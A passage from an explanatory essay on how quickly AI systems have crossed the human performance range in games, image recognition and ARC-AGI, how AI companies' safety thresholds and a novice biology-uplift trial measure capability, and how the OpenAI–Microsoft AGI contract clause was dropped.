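| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years (1957 to 2006) |
| Draughts | about 4 years | about 38 years (1956 to 1994) |
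| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) |
| StarCraft, a video game | about 0 years | about 21 years (1998 to 2018), to a strong professional |
| Recognising images | over 14 years | 3 years (2012 to 2015), to a trained person |

Bostrom expected the first stage to be the slower one, but only image recognition fits his prediction. The first stage was faster in all four games.

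Chess has the best records. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start of the crossing to 1957, when a program was rated about 800, which is typical of a beginner. The crossing ends in 2006, when a program rated 2,902 passed the 2,851 of Kasparov, the best human player at the time. Deep Blue had beaten him in 1997, but one match doesn't show which player is stronger overall. The early ratings are uncertain because they come from a graph without sources.

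Chess programs also seem to have taken less time to go from ordinary to top human play if we count from an average chess player, rated about 1,500, instead of a beginner. If the programs had improved steadily, they would have reached 1,500 in about 1973 and passed Kasparov 33 years later. But an average chess player has practised far more than an average adult, so a beginner may be closer to the ordinary human level.

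Chess programs kept improving after they passed the best human players. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3,558, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006, compared with about 43 a year while programs were crossing the human range. On this point the chess record fits Yudkowsky's line, which continues past Einstein.

The other dates are less secure:

- For draughts, the evidence of beginner-level play in 1956 is a television demonstration and a rise in IBM's share price. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) ends the crossing in 1994, when a program drew six games with the world champion before he withdrew because of illness.
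- Early Go programs rarely played in human tournaments, so Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, had to rely on informed guesses about when they passed the beginners.
- Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, relied on private conversations for the starting date. The machine that beat a leading professional in 2018 might have done worse if it could not give commands faster than a human can.

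In the image task, a person or program gets five guesses at what a picture shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that five people, the researchers and a few friends, scored between 74 and 89 percent, with a median of 81. One person who had trained by studying the categories got about 95 percent right. A program passed the median in 2012 and the trained person in 2015. The best program of 2010 got only 72 percent right, less than any of the five, so programs took between three and five years to go from the level of the weakest of the five to that of the trained person.

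These cases show that machines can take decades to cross the human range in a single skill, even if human brains are very similar. They are weaker evidence about general intelligence, because engineers built most of these programs for one task. AI Impacts accepts that past crossing times would be a poorer guide to future ones if AI systems began to improve themselves.

Yudkowsky later conceded on X that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from the apparent level of a village idiot to that of Einstein. He added that the gap was still less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. That is still a short time for governments to agree on a treaty.

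### Nine months on one benchmark

Progress on ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles, was much faster. The best AI systems scored about 3 percent in May 2025. By February 2026, nine months later, the leading score had passed the human panel's average of 60 percent, and in July 2026 it reached 92.5 percent.

Nobody can say whether the models have passed the best human, because no participant has a score on the whole test to compare with 92.5 percent. The starting score of 3 percent is also misleading, because the benchmark's makers wanted puzzles that people could solve and the models of the time could not. Those models were not necessarily as far behind people at everything else. Once the puzzles were public, companies also knew what to aim for.

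The nine months still matter to anyone who hopes to use the ordinary level as a warning. A team that started recruiting a representative sample of adults in May 2025 would have had to design the study, test everyone and publish within nine months to report the crossing as it happened. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 then rose from under 1 percent to more than 60 percent in less than half a year.

A machine may also acquire a rare and dangerous ability before it has every ordinary one, so a warning based on the ordinary human level could come too late. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could solve almost all of one set of research-level mathematics problems, but nobody had shown that any system could learn an unfamiliar job over several months as a new employee does. When abilities are this uneven, we would learn more from testing for the dangerous ones than from waiting for a machine to match ordinary people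 in everything.

### What safety policies measure

AI companies mostly test for particular abilities, and few of their thresholds refer to ordinary people. They closely monitor the ability to do AI research, because a system that speeds up this research could leave less time to prepare for AI's other effects. In October 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, it announced that it had reached the first goal. It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

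OpenAI's safety policy uses a similar comparison to set a limit rather than a goal. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if its effect is like giving each of the company's researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Very few adults could do that engineer's job, so a machine could be well above the ordinary level and still not reach this threshold.

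Anthropic's policy has a threshold that does not depend on matching any person. It concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, so that two years' worth takes one. If a machine does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole work goes faster by this factor:

1 / (1 − *p* + *p* / *s*)

A machine that did half of the work almost instantly would double the pace, even if it was useless at the other half. One that did 90 percent of the work twice as fast would make the whole go only 1.8 times as fast. A machine could therefore double the pace while lacking several abilities that every adult has, and one that matched ordinary adults in everything could still fail to do so.

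For biological weapons, companies also want to know how much further a person with little training gets with a model's help. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of this in 2026. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled the work of building a virus. One group could use large language models, and the other had only the internet.

In the group with language models, 5.2 percent completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the group without them, or about four people compared with five. With so few successes, the true effect of the models could plausibly be anything from a fall of about nine percentage points to a rise of about six, which would nearly double the success rate. The group with language models did better on four of the five separate tasks. For example, 69 percent of them succeeded in growing cells,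 compared with 55 percent of the others, but chance could explain that difference too.

Language models were already doing well on written biology tests in 2025, so the trial is a reason not to treat a high test score as a measure of what a novice can do with the model. It offers no reassurance about the much stronger models of late 2026.

### The contract that depended on AGI

For almost seven years, a business contract also included a definition of AGI. Willison (2026) traces the definition in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, starting in 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology.

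Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to define AGI by profit, according to documents that the news site The Information described in December 2024. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, the two companies could have argued for years about whether a system qualified.

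That test is clearer than the charter, but it has little to do with human ability. A machine as capable as an ordinary adult might earn its maker very little if ten rivals sold similar machines cheaply, while a machine with far narrower abilities might earn $100 billion if nobody else could make it.

OpenAI (2025) announced in October that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. If the panel agreed, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology but keep a right to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard asked how the experts would decide. In February 2026, the two companies said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed.

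The panel never had to answer. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) published new terms under which it pays Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but other companies may now have one too. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison infers from its wording that the clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the panel no longer exists and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI. So when Greg Brockman said of AGI in September 2026 that he thought "we're there", his statement did not put any of Microsoft's rights at risk.

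### Choosing a reference group for a purpose

The companies replaced a disputed threshold with dates and a sum of money, which suits a contract because a court can check them. Other purposes call for other comparisons:

| Purpose | What to compare the machine with |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether it has general intelligence | ordinary adults |
| Predicting whether employers will use it to replace workers | people who do the job, including what they cost |
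| Judging the risk of mass surveillance or fraud | ordinary adults, allowing for the number and speed of copies |
| Judging how much it helps an attacker | what novices achieve without it |
| Judging how much it speeds up research | the pace of research without it |
| Predicting discoveries that few people could make | the best people in the field |

Ordinary ability matters more for employment than for science, since people of ordinary ability do most jobs after weeks or months of training. But employers will also consider cost. A machine that equals a clerk but costs $60 an hour will replace few clerks who earn $25, while a slightly worse one that costs $1 might replace many.

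The LessWrong commenter's objection is right about the last row of the table, where comparing a machine with ordinary people would badly understate the ability needed to make a rare discovery. However, someone who waits for a machine that can match the best scientists may pay too little attention to one that can do ordinary work in a million places at once. Even if such a machine never discovered anything, it could put many people out of work and let a government read everyone's letters.
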